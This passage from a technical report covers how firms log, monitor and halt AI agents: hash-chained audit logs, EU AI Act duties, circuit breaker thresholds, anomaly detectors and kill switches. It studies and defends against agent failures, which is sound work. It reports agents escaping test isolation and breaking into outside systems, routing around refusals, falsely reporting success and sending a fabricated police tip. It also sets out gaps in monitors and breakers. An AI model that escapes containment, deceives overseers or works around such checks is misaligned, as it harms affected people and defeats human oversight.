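With outside anchoring, the firm regularly sends the latest hash and the number of records to a party it doesn't control, such as a timestamping service or an auditor. The hash reveals nothing about the trades. If the firm later rewrites or deletes a record from before the anchor, its log will no longer match. Records added since the last anchor can still be changed without detection. If the options agent sends 40 orders in ten minutes and the firm anchors every five minutes, an insider who acts just before an anchor could remove all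 trace of about 20 orders.

Even with anchoring, it is hard to show an outsider just one record, because connecting an early record to the anchored hash requires every record after it. A law firm that wants to prove to a court what its agent searched for on Monday would have to hand over other clients' searches too.

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs. With four records, the software hashes each one, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, and finally hashes those two results together. The firm anchors this final hash, called the root. To prove that record 3 belongs to the tree, the firm supplies record 3, the hash of record 4, and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The court recomputes the root from these and compares it with the anchored one.

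Each doubling of the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so a million records (about 2<sup>20</sup>) need about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A similarly short proof can show that today's tree contains all of yesterday's records unchanged. Neither proof shows that the firm recorded every search.

To detect false or missing records, the firm needs a second source that the wrapper doesn't write. The trading desk can compare its log with the broker's statement every day, and the law firm can compare its own with the document store's access log. If an order appears on the broker's statement but has no intent record, it bypassed the wrapper. Toyoda and colleagues similarly compared each control's log with events from the kernel.

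### What *Auditable Agents* shows

In *Auditable Agents*, a position paper from April 2026, Nian and colleagues argue that nobody can hold an agent system accountable unless its records meet five conditions:

- Action recoverability: the log contains the actions that matter, with enough detail to reconstruct them.
- Lifecycle coverage: it includes retries, refusals, approvals and handovers.
- Policy checkability: an auditor can determine from it whether the agent complied.
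- Responsibility attribution: it links each action to the people and programs behind it.
- Evidence integrity: an auditor can detect changes to it.

The researchers propose measures for each. Suppose an options agent takes 20 actions that matter, and the log contains 18 of them with nine of the twelve required fields. The log's action coverage is 90% and its record fidelity is 75%. But if the approver is one of the three missing fields, the log can't show whether any of the 20 actions followed the approval rule. A log can therefore score fairly well on both measures and still be useless for checking approvals. A system counts as auditable when seven such measures pass thresholds set for that deployment, but the paper gives no guidance on where to set them.

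The first of its three parts of evidence is a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without validating it. The researchers reason that a system with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That seems plausible, but the scan didn't measure whether anyone could audit the projects.

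AEGIS is evidence that a firm can check and record an agent's calls without much delay, though the firewall's reported median delay of 8.3 milliseconds may leave out the time needed to create the records. The paper's summary gives that figure for checks "with tamper-evident records", but Yuan and colleagues list only extraction, the network exchange, classification and policy evaluation as what they timed, not signing. AEGIS logs the program that made a call and its session, but not the full chain when one agent delegates to another.

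The third part covers what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. The researchers' method slightly biases each agent's choice of words, which leaves a statistical pattern that an auditor with the right key can detect. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the correct agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. The method can't check policies or repair an altered log. It also requires control over how the model picks words, and a firm that rents a model usually lacks that control.

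The researchers acknowledge that all three parts use tools they built themselves. They didn't examine any commercial systems or carry out a complete audit of a deployed agent, which would involve finding a known violation and tracing who was responsible. The paper gives firms a good checklist for their logs, but not yet a tested audit method.

### Full records against confidentiality and erasure

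A complete log also contains confidential information. The medication agent's arguments include patients' names and drugs, and the documents agent's results may contain whole letters. Even a list of searches could reveal to an opponent that a client is considering settlement. People may also have a right to have their data erased under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), with exceptions that include records the firm is legally required to keep. Nian and colleagues discuss this conflict between privacy and record-keeping but don't establish which privacy methods leave enough detail for an audit. Patient-data rules and legal privilege impose further requirements, which the healthcare and legal sections cover.

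Redaction removes sensitive content before the wrapper writes the record. It suits passwords and access keys, which no auditor needs, but works badly for facts that a rule depends on. If the log omits the drug's name, nobody can later determine whether the agent respected the patient's allergies. The hospital can often replace the patient's name with an internal number and keep the rest.

In field-level encryption, the wrapper encrypts each sensitive field with a key specific to the patient or legal matter. Staff can read the time, the tool and the decision, but an investigator needs permission to decrypt the content. To erase a patient's data, the hospital destroys every copy of that patient's key. The hash chain must cover the encrypted text, because nobody could verify a hash of the readable text after the key was destroyed. Before designing the log, the firm should ask lawyers whether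 destroying a key satisfies a legal duty to erase.

The third option is to keep the content in a separate store with tighter access. The main log holds only a reference and a hash, so the firm can delete a letter without altering the chain. A plain hash can leak short content, though, because someone could hash every drug and dose on the hospital's list until one matched. To prevent this, the wrapper adds a long random number to the content before hashing it, stores the number with the content, and deletes both together.

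After a firm erases a record, an auditor can still verify that the record existed at a certain time, but can no longer replay the decision. Before agreeing to delete anything early, a firm should therefore decide how long it needs to be able to replay its decisions.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs from systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and certain products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices that need an outside assessment. Annex III doesn't list securities orders or a law firm's own document searches, so the options agent and the documents agent probably fall outside it. The medication agent could qualify as a medical device or as a safety component of one.

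Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. aai-institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify which data other high-risk systems must record. Article 12 doesn't require a hash chain or a signature either.

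The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must build in this logging. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the provider to keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, the same duty for the logs it controls. A hospital that runs the medication agent on its own servers therefore keeps the logs, unless the vendor hosts them, in which case the vendor keeps them. Financial institutions keep theirs with the records that financial law already requires.

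Logs must be kept for at least six months, and the period must suit the system's purpose. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not use them to investigate a drug error discovered in the seventh month. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period.

Deployers must also monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. If they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

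None of these duties applies yet, because the Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Omnibus did not change the wording of the three logging articles, but it requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where equivalent product laws may limit some of the Act's requirements for Annex I systems. Those requirements could include the logging rules.

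If a vendor sells the first unit of a medication agent before 2 August 2028, the duties apply to that type and model only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private hospital's system could in principle stay exempt indefinitely, but vendors update agents often, and replacing the language model may well count as a significant change.

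## How a circuit breaker decides to trip

A circuit breaker checks much the same records that an auditor reads after the event, but it does so while the agent is still running. The usual software design was made for services that fail, and it needs several changes before it suits an agent.

### Closed, open and half-open

*Circuit Breaker* (Fowler, 2014) describes the version most programmers know. As in electrical wiring, a closed breaker lets calls through and an open one stops them.

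| State | What happens to a call | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | The breaker passes it on and counts failures | The count reaches a threshold, such as five |
| Open | The breaker returns an error at once, without contacting the service | A waiting period, such as 30 seconds, runs out |
| Half-open | The breaker lets a trial call through | A success closes the breaker, and a failure starts another waiting period |

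In Fowler's sample code, any success resets the failure count to zero. If every third call succeeds, the count never passes two, even though the service fails most of the time. He suggests tripping on a failure rate instead, such as 50%, with different thresholds for different errors. A failure rate is unreliable when there are few calls, because one failure in two calls is also 50%. Microsoft (2025) warns that a very low minimum number of calls, or a very short sampling period, raises the risk of false trips.

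The waiting period makes sense because many network faults clear up by themselves, as Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* explains. An overloaded broker may recover within 30 seconds, but an agent that has misread the broker's replies probably won't, because the misreading stays in its conversation and influences the next call.

The trial call doesn't help either. The broker accepted all 40 of the options agent's repeated orders. Even if something had opened the breaker, the trial call would have been a 41st order, and its success would have closed the breaker again. Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, which introduces a reliability package for agents, describes a similar case in which an agent approves a fraudulent transaction while the monitoring dashboard shows only successful requests.

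A firm therefore needs a conventional breaker for each tool, which can close by itself when the tool recovers, and a separate breaker for the agent's behaviour.

### Signals that the agent is wrong

| Signal | A fault it can reveal | Legitimate work that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Call rate | The medication agent requests one chart in a loop | A ward admits ten patients at once |
| Repeated identical calls | The options agent resends an order that went through | The agent checks an order's status every minute |
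| Denied calls | An agent tries several routes around a refusal | A badly written new rule refuses ordinary work |
| Spending or exposure | Small permitted orders add up to a large position | A trader protects several holdings in one morning |
| Volume of data read | The documents agent reads a whole matter to answer a narrow question | A lawyer prepares for trial |
| Unfamiliar sequence of tools | The documents agent follows a search with its first ever email | The firm has just added an email tool |
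| Divergence from outside records | The broker lists 40 orders for one instruction | The broker's list is a few seconds out of date |

Repeated calls are the easiest to detect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends hashing each tool's name together with its arguments and breaking the loop when the same hash appears a set number of times. The hash should leave out details that may change between attempts. If the options agent raises its limit price from $2.40 to $2.41 when it resends an order, and the hash includes every argument, the duplicate gets a different hash and isn't counted as a repeat. The guide also recommends capping the number of steps in one task, for example at 50.

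A circuit breaker needs to tolerate some refusals, since an agent often corrects its call after one. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) return feedback with each refusal and let the agent retry up to a set limit. After that, they block the call permanently and send a person the full history.

"Spending" can mean what the agent costs to run or the money it commits. Many products measure the running cost, which is mostly model fees. A trading desk has to measure the money committed, because the 40 orders might have cost a few dollars in fees while committing $480,000.

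Outside records can reveal faults that don't appear in the agent's own account. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that keep issuing actions consistent with their reasoning but not with the real state of the system. It attributes this to agent loops that never check for progress or a reason to stop. The options agent has this fault. The trader gave one instruction, so a breaker that compares instructions with the broker's list of orders could trip at the second order.

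### Hard limits

A hard limit is a number the firm fixes in advance, based on how much loss or disclosure it can tolerate. Suppose the desk halts the agent when an order would push the total committed within ten minutes above $50,000. Each order costs $12,000, so the breaker trips at the fifth order, with $48,000 committed instead of $480,000. A hard limit doesn't need data on how the agent normally behaves, and a compliance officer can explain the trip in one sentence.

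A slower fault can stay below the limit. Two mistaken orders every ten minutes commit only $24,000 in each period, but over $1.1 million in eight hours. The desk should therefore add a daily limit on money committed. For quantities with no obvious maximum, such as calls or documents read, it can compare current behaviour with a baseline.

### The cumulative sum

The standard statistical rule for a lasting change is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) traces to a 1954 paper by Page. Applied to calls per minute, it is:

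S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

Here x(t) is the number of calls in minute t, m is the normal number, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The breaker trips when S exceeds a threshold h. Suppose the agent normally makes m = 4 calls a minute, with k = 3 and h = 20. S then rises only in minutes with more than seven calls. Starting from S = 0, a steady new rate has these effects:

| New rate (calls a minute) | Change in S each minute | Breaker trips | Calls made by then |
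|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +23 | In minute 1 | 30 |
| 10 | +3 | In minute 7 | 70 |
| 8 | +1 | In minute 21 | 168 |
| 7 | 0 | Never | No limit |

The breaker trips almost immediately on a fast loop and eventually on a small drift. A simple limit of 20 calls in any one minute would catch only the loop.

The allowance, k, determines how large a drift must be to count. A common choice is to put the dividing line halfway between the old average and the new one, as *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026) does for radio signals. With k = 3, the line is at seven calls, halfway between four and ten, so the rule suits a rise to ten. With k = 2, the rule would detect a rise to eight in 11 minutes instead of 21, but ordinary busy spells would trip the breaker more often.

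The max(0, …) keeps S from falling below zero during quiet periods. Without it, an agent that made no calls for eight hours overnight would start the morning with S at −3,360. It could then loop at 30 calls a minute for nearly two and a half hours before the breaker tripped.

The last time S was zero is also a rough estimate of when the change began, as *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) notes. In the drift to eight calls, an investigator can use this estimate to find the 168 calls that need review.

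This breaker would still not trip on the 40 repeated orders. Forty orders in ten minutes is four a minute, which is the normal rate for all calls, so S would stay at zero if the agent did nothing else. The desk has to count orders separately from price quotes and other reads, and keep the hard limit on exposure.

Choosing h is difficult because real calls come in bursts. If calls arrived independently at an average of four a minute, S would practically never reach 20 by chance. But a trader who asks for prices on 30 holdings can cause 30 legitimate calls in a minute and trip the breaker. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) criticises classic methods for setting their thresholds by assuming a known or simple pattern of normal behaviour, which is impractical for the inputs and outputs of language models.

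The baseline can also shift for harmless reasons. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists sources of drift including changes to the model, the tools, the retrieval system and the rules for refusals. A firm should therefore choose h by replaying its own past traffic, and do so again when it changes any of these.

### How often legitimate work trips the breaker

A low rate of false flags can still produce regular false trips. The AEGIS firewall, for example, wrongly flagged 1.2% of benign calls in its developers' test. Suppose a breaker trips when three of 20 calls receive a flag. If the false flags are independent, the probabilities for one window of 20 benign calls are:

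- no flags: 0.988<sup>20</sup> = 78.55%
- one flag: 20 × 0.012 × 0.988<sup>19</sup> = 19.08%
- two flags: 190 × 0.012<sup>2</sup> × 0.988<sup>18</sup> = 2.20%
- three or more: the remaining 0.17%

A firm with 50,000 calls a day has 2,500 separate windows, so it would get about four false trips a day. A rolling window would produce more, because three flags could trip the breaker even if they would have been split between two separate windows.

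The calculation is wrong if false flags cluster on one kind of call, as AEGIS's did on SQL queries with an OR in the filter. Suppose such queries make up 2% of a hospital's calls and the firewall wrongly flags 60% of them. The overall false-flag rate is still 1.2%. But an agent preparing a report may run 20 of these queries in a row, and the chance that fewer than three are flagged is about 1 in 200,000. If all the queries come in runs like this, they fill 50 windows a day, and almost every one trips the breaker.

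The hospital would have about 50 false trips a day instead of four, all of them during the same kind of work. The staff who need those reports would soon ask somebody to switch the breaker off. The best remedy is to correct the faulty pattern. Until then, the breaker could count repeated flags from one pattern as a single flag, but this would slow its response to a real attack that repeats one technique.

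### What the breaker halts and who may reset it

A breaker can halt one session, one agent, one tool, the work for one customer, or the firm's whole fleet of agents. Narrower breakers let more legitimate work continue. MuleSoft, which sells a kill switch for single agents, complains that on most platforms the only way to stop an agent is to shut down the environment it runs in, which also stops every healthy agent there.

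Narrow breakers also have less data, and a fault can spread across them. If the harness restarts the options agent in a new session after each supposed failure, 40 orders are spread over 40 sessions, and no session looks unusual. A limit on the whole trading account would still catch the total. If a model update raises the call rate of 50 agents from four a minute to seven each, none of their individual breakers trips, because seven is exactly where S stops rising. But the fleet's total rises from 200 calls a minute to 350, which is easy to detect.

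How much a breaker should stop depends on where the fault is. If the order tool returns misleading replies to every agent, the breaker should stop that tool. If one client's letters contain planted instructions, the law firm can halt work on that client's matter and let the documents agent continue on others.

Hysteresis means using a stricter threshold for restarting than for halting. Suppose a breaker stops new orders when exposure that the desk can't explain passes $50,000. If it allowed orders again at $49,999, the agent could stop and start repeatedly as prices moved. Requiring exposure to fall below $20,000 avoids this. The call rate can't serve as a restart signal because it drops to zero as soon as the breaker halts the agent. A breaker that restarted the agent whenever the rate looked normal would restart a looping agent after a minute.

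Fowler recommends that operations staff be able to trip or reset a breaker, and that the software log every change of state. For agents in regulated work, many more people should probably be able to trip the breaker than to reset it. Any trader or nurse who sees something wrong should be able to stop the agent. The agent must never have access to the reset function. A trader who is waiting for an order has a reason to restart the agent too soon, so someone else should decide when to reset the breaker, after an engineer has found the cause. A reset for the whole fleet could require two people.

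### Brooker's objection

Brooker, an AWS engineer whose work now includes safety and policy for agents, argues in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (2022) that a breaker can turn a partial failure into a total one. He describes a database that stores names from A to H on one machine, I to R on another and S to Z on a third. If the first machine is overloaded, requests for Aaron fail while those for Jane and Tracy succeed. The breaker is useless if it doesn't trip, but if it does, it needlessly blocks the requests for Jane and Tracy. Engineers design such systems to keep partly working when one machine fails, and a tripped breaker prevents that.

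In a hospital, if a medication agent serves ten wards and the laboratory results for one ward stop arriving, a breaker on the whole agent stops its work for the other nine as well.

One fix is to use a smaller breaker for each part of the service. This requires the calling program to know how the service is divided, and Brooker says it usually doesn't and mostly shouldn't. A hospital knows its own wards, so it can have one breaker for each, although each breaker will have only a tenth of the data.

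*Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022) describes Brooker's simulation of a circuit breaker that blocks only retries and lets every first attempt through, as some of his readers had proposed. With 100 clients, the breakers began to trip at about half the intended failure rate because each client relied on its own small sample of requests. Dividing the same traffic among 1,000 clients made the early tripping worse. Brooker compared the breaker with a token bucket, in which each retry uses up a token and each success adds a fraction of one. The bucket reduces retries gradually instead of switching them off, but with many small clients it emptied too slowly and allowed too many retries.

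For the options agent, blocking retries would have been enough. The wrapper would have let the first order through and refused the other 39, provided it recognised them as repeats.

A breaker can also slow work down instead of stopping it. Slack built breakers that defer or drop some requests in its system for testing and releasing software. A trading agent's breaker could similarly hold orders for approval while price quotes continue.

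Brooker's argument holds only if the calls that still succeed are worth making. If an agent has misunderstood its task, its successful calls do the damage, and it may be right to stop them all. A trading desk that doesn't know what went wrong can reasonably halt every copy of the agent and restart each one after checking it. A hospital can do that only if staff are ready to take over the agent's work, since patients still need their drugs.

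### The settings in Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit includes several breakers, in packages that Microsoft still labels a public preview. *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), a draft specification from Microsoft, defines one that opens when its failure count reaches five. The settings table calls these failures "consecutive", but under the detailed rules each success subtracts one from the count instead of resetting it, and the count can't go below zero, which makes it a cumulative sum. If failures are independent, an agent that fails 10% of its calls will trip this breaker after about 83,000 calls on average, and one that fails 40% will trip it after about 74.

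The breaker's design includes a half-open state, but the preview never enters it, so a person must reset the breaker. The breaker also opens if its own code fails. Microsoft's *Agent Reliability Engineering*, a tutorial for the same toolkit, shows a different breaker that opens after three failures, waits 30 seconds and then allows one trial call. A firm has to check which of the two it is using.

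Both of these count failures. For behaviour, Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting* describes a detector that gives each agent a score in each session:

score = (actual call rate ÷ baseline rate) × privilege multiplier

The multiplier is 1 for ordinary calls and rises to 3 when an agent with the lowest privileges calls functions at the highest level. The breaker trips at a score of 10 and stays open until an operator resets it.

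In the sample settings, the baseline is ten calls a second, so an options agent that normally makes four calls a minute would need to make 100 a second to reach a score of 10. The sample detector can't measure a rate that high, because it stores at most 1,000 calls for its 60-second window. Its maximum is 1,000 ÷ 60, or about 16.7 calls a second, which gives a score of 1.67, or 5 with the largest multiplier. If the code follows the published formula, this breaker can't trip at these settings.

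The specification has the opposite problem in its error budget, the share of failures that the firm will accept. The burn rate should equal 1 when an agent fails exactly as often as its target allows, and a critical alert starts at 10. But the formula divides a fraction of events by a budget per second, so an agent exactly on a 99.5% success target over 30 days would have a burn rate of about 2.6 million. The code may well differ from the documentation in both cases. A firm can find out by running a deliberate loop against dummy accounts before it relies on either alarm.

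The reliability tutorial also has a detector for "rogue" agents that combines three signals. The first is the use of tools outside a permitted list. The second is a call rate more than 2.5 standard deviations from normal. If call rates were normally distributed, they would exceed this threshold on the high side in about 0.6% of one-minute windows, or about nine a day. The third is the entropy of the agent's actions, which is zero when every action is the same and grows with variety. The detector treats values below 0.3 as a sign of a loop and values above 3.5 as a sign of chaos. An agent needs at least 12 different actions to exceed 3.5, so one with three tools might never do so. If the detector counts tool names, a documents agent that only searches would always score zero, and its normal work would look like a loop.

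### Measurements on agent traces

Several published studies have tested anomaly detectors on traces, the step-by-step records of agents' runs. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model acting as judge detected 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of legitimate ones. A detector based on fixed patterns caught 86% of rogue runs but also flagged 78% of legitimate ones, which makes it useless as a breaker.

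Rogue runs made up 8.1% of that test set, which *StepShield* treats as a realistic rate. At that rate, about 60% of the judge's alerts are correct. But operators would soon withdraw a production agent that went rogue in one run out of 12. If the true rate is one in 1,000, only 1.7% of the judge's alerts are correct, so a breaker that halted the agent on every alert would make about 59 false trips for each correct one.

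Detectors that learn normal behaviour can do well in familiar settings. *TraceAegis* (2025) checks each run against learned patterns and outperformed general-purpose models on its own benchmark, which includes a clinical triage agent. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that TraceAegis has an F1 score above 0.94 but needs labelled templates for each scenario. The paper also cites another detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that flagged 66.7% of benign data.

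Some failures are hard to detect because the agent reports success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a small text classifier on such cases in the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. When the classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, but half of its flags were wrong. The best language-model judge used Claude Sonnet 4.5, since superseded, and found 13%. The classifier took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for the judge. It is accurate enough to choose runs for a person to review, but not to halt a hospital's agent.

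The cumulative sum has had mixed results with language models. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies it to several measures of an agent's behaviour at once, and tests it on four kinds of injected fault, which it describes as a narrow selection. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tried it on long dialogues, where quality can decline gradually. The paper tuned the rule on GPT-4o-mini, then applied it unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. The rule detected 6 of 18 declining dialogues with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simple threshold on a different measure detected 11 and 16, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable dialogues.

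These are older models, and the dialogues involved no orders or prescriptions. The failure to transfer still matters because a firm that replaces its model may have to tune the breaker again. In some dialogues the decline began with the first turn, so the supposedly normal period already contained the fault. If an agent misbehaves from its first day, a breaker calibrated on that behaviour could treat it as normal.

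All these figures come from benchmarks or experiments. No firm or vendor appears to have published field data on agent breakers, such as how often they trip, how many trips are false, or how much harm they prevent. A firm can measure its own rate of false trips by running the breaker in shadow mode and having someone judge whether each recorded trip was justified.

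## What a halt stops and how work resumes

An agent may be partway through several actions when a breaker or a kill switch halts it. When the trading desk stops its options agent, some orders may already be at the exchange, a scheduler may hold a script the agent wrote an hour earlier, and other agents may be working on tasks it gave them. Ending the program that runs the model affects none of these. Participants at a workshop in May raised the same concern with NIST, the US standards institute, warning that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

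### The steps of a halt

Suppose the options agent has started to repeat its order for 50 puts, and a trader halts it. A complete halt runs roughly in this order:

1. Block new calls. The gateway refuses every call from the agent. This comes first because it takes effect in one place and destroys no evidence.
2. Revoke credentials, in case the agent has a route around the gateway. Some services accept a signed token until it expires, without checking whether the issuer has withdrawn it. If the agent holds a ten-minute token of this kind, it could still send 40 orders at its current pace of four a minute.
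3. Stop sub-agents and scheduled jobs. Advice on ServiceNow's website about its own agents has separate steps for ending the current run, deactivating the trigger that starts new runs, and switching the agent off. An administrator who takes only the first may find the agent running again at the next trigger.
4. Cancel pending actions. The desk asks the broker to cancel any orders that haven't traded. Staff need their own credential for this, because the agent's no longer works.
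5. Reconcile with outside systems. Staff compare the desk's log with the broker's list and record what happened to each order.
6. Preserve evidence. Ending a session may delete the agent's conversation and working files, so staff should copy them as soon as the block is in place. An October guide from three US agencies, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises, also recommends keeping network logs and rejected tool calls.
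7. Notify people. The broker, the trader who gave the instruction and the compliance department all need to know, as does anyone else whose systems the agent used.

Different people can take several of these steps at once, and nobody should delay calling the broker because a colleague is still copying files.

### Instructions already sent

A bank or broker processes an instruction whether or not the agent that sent it is still running. The documentation for a small agent project, GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, includes network requests already sent among the limitations of its stop command. An opinion piece in Gulf News illustrates the problem with a payment. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent tells the bank to pay a supplier $9,000, and someone halts the agent two seconds later. What staff can do depends on the bank's answer:

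| Bank's answer | State of the payment | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Pending" | The bank has the instruction but hasn't released the money | Ask the bank to cancel, then confirm that it did |
| "Completed" | The supplier has the money | Ask the supplier for a refund |
| No answer, or "not found" | Unknown | Keep asking, and don't send a new payment |

A payment that the bank's enquiry system reports as "not found" may still be waiting in a queue that the system doesn't search. If staff conclude that it was lost and pay the supplier by hand, the original may go through an hour later.

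### Idempotency keys and compensating actions

An idempotency key is a unique code attached to a request so that the request takes effect only once, even if the sender repeats it. The bank stores the key with the result of the first request. If another request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result and moves no more money. Staff who still want the $9,000 payment can therefore resend it safely under its original key. If they suspect the payment was a mistake, they shouldn't resend it, because the bank will pay the supplier if the first request never arrived.

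The key has to identify the trader's or manager's instruction, not the individual call. If the harness creates a new key each time the options agent sends its order, all 40 orders take effect. Services also tend to delete old keys, so a request repeated a week later may count as new.

A compensating action, such as a refund, offsets an earlier action. The 40 orders bought 2,000 contracts, but the desk wanted only 50, so it would have to sell 1,950. If the price has fallen from $2.40 to $2.10 a share, the sale loses 1,950 × 100 × $0.30 = $58,500 before fees. Selling that many may also push the price down. The sale is a new order that could fail or go out twice, so it needs its own policy check, record and key. A person should place it while the agent is halted.

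Neither method can undo a settlement memo emailed to the opposing lawyer or a dose already given. A key would stop only a second copy of the email, and asking the lawyer to delete it might at most limit how it is used. For these actions, the firm has to rely on the check before the call.

### How many calls get out

The delay before a halt takes effect has three parts. Detection runs from the first wrong call until somebody or something notices. Command is the time taken to decide and give the order to stop. Propagation is the time the order takes to reach every place that must obey it. At a steady rate of r calls a minute, the number that get out is:

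calls = r × (detection + command + propagation)

At four orders a minute and $12,000 an order, three arrangements at the trading desk would give these results:

| Arrangement | Detection | Command | Propagation | Orders sent | Money committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The breaker blocks the agent at the gateway | 60 s | 0 s | 1 s | 4 | $48,000 |
| The breaker alerts a trader, who takes five minutes to decide | 60 s | 300 s | 1 s | 24 | $288,000 |
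| The same, with a slower switch | 60 s | 300 s | 35 s | 26 | $312,000 |

The faster switch prevents two orders, while removing the trader's decision prevents 20. Propagation time matters more for an agent that acts quickly. A documents agent that opens five letters a second would open another 175 in 35 seconds.

Participants at the NIST workshop also warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This is a good reason to have the breaker stop the agent before a person reviews the decision. Gulf News reports that, for OpenAI's most severe monitoring alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. A trading agent left running for those 30 minutes could commit another $1.44 million.

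Detection can take far longer than either of the other parts. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to police in Philadelphia on 18 July and that nobody noticed for 72 days. A faster kill switch would not have shortened that delay.

### What the current controls cut off

The 35 seconds in the last row of the table is the longest that OpenAI says its Control Room system takes to stop a job. OpenAI announced the system in November, after agents in its security tests escaped their isolation in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each research job sends an identifier with every request for model output, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once Control Room receives an order to stop a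 job, it denies the job further output. However, the system reuses the results of recent checks for a while to cope with the volume of requests, so a stopped job can keep receiving output for up to 35 seconds. Control Room fails closed, which means that jobs receive no output if it stops working.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI's figure excludes the time needed to detect a problem and decide to intervene. Cutting off the model may also leave a job's other code running, such as a script the agent had already written to send orders. OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system and no count of false alerts that led it to stop a job. Control Room covers only OpenAI's own research, so law firms that rent OpenAI's models can't use it to halt their agents.

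Commercial products stop agents at other points. JetStream Security's AI Kill Switch revokes a single agent's access rights, and the company says that other agents keep working and that staff can reverse the shutdown (Help Net Security, *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*). Microsoft's *Stop a session* describes a command that ends one session of an agent that Microsoft hosts. The command returns an empty response when it succeeds, so a developer has to look elsewhere for the calls the session had already sent. On T-Systems' agent platform, an administrator can stop one run or all of them, but the software checks for the stop signal only between steps, so a halt during a three-minute step may take up to three minutes.

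| Control | What it cuts off | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Control Room | Model output for one research job | Scripts and calls that the model has already produced |
| JetStream's AI Kill Switch | One agent's access rights | Actions that other systems have already accepted |
| Microsoft's session stop | One hosted session | The agent's other sessions |
| T-Systems' stop buttons | One run, or all runs for an agent or customer | The current step, until it ends |
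| ServiceNow's controls | The run, its trigger or the whole agent | Whichever of these the administrator leaves on |

For the options agent, cutting off access to the broker is most urgent. A documents agent that has already read confidential letters could still put them into a draft, so the law firm should cut off the model as well. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to be able to restrict both an agent's network access and its communication with the model's infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

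### Alternatives to a full stop

| Mode | What the agent may do | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Nothing | Nobody yet knows what went wrong | Legitimate work stops too |
| Read-only | Look things up | The fault concerns what the agent sends or changes | Reading can disclose secrets |
| Reduced limits | Take smaller or fewer actions | Staff understand the fault and can tolerate small errors | Small errors add up |
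| Handover | Pass its unfinished work to a person | The work can't wait | Staff must be free and know where the work stands |

Read-only mode would let the options agent keep fetching prices, but it would not stop a faulty documents agent from reading the wrong client's files. Reduced limits are risky when the agent is repeating an action. With a limit of five contracts per order, 40 repeated orders would still buy 200 contracts, four times what the desk needed. Handover requires a list of the work in progress, such as medication proposals awaiting a signature. The wrapper should be able to produce that list from its own records, because the agent may be unable to.

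After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its most advanced models on its research computers only for certain kinds of run, including those that could execute code. It could limit the pause this way because it could tell which runs had that ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation that can't establish how far an incident reaches may suspend far more than it needs to. Saul (2026), who manages the AWS team that helps customers with security incidents, advises firms to list every credential their AI systems use and decide in advance what they can isolate without breaking production. He also advises them to work out the consequences of doing nothing, which an operator under pressure may forget.

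### Guidance and law on stopping agents

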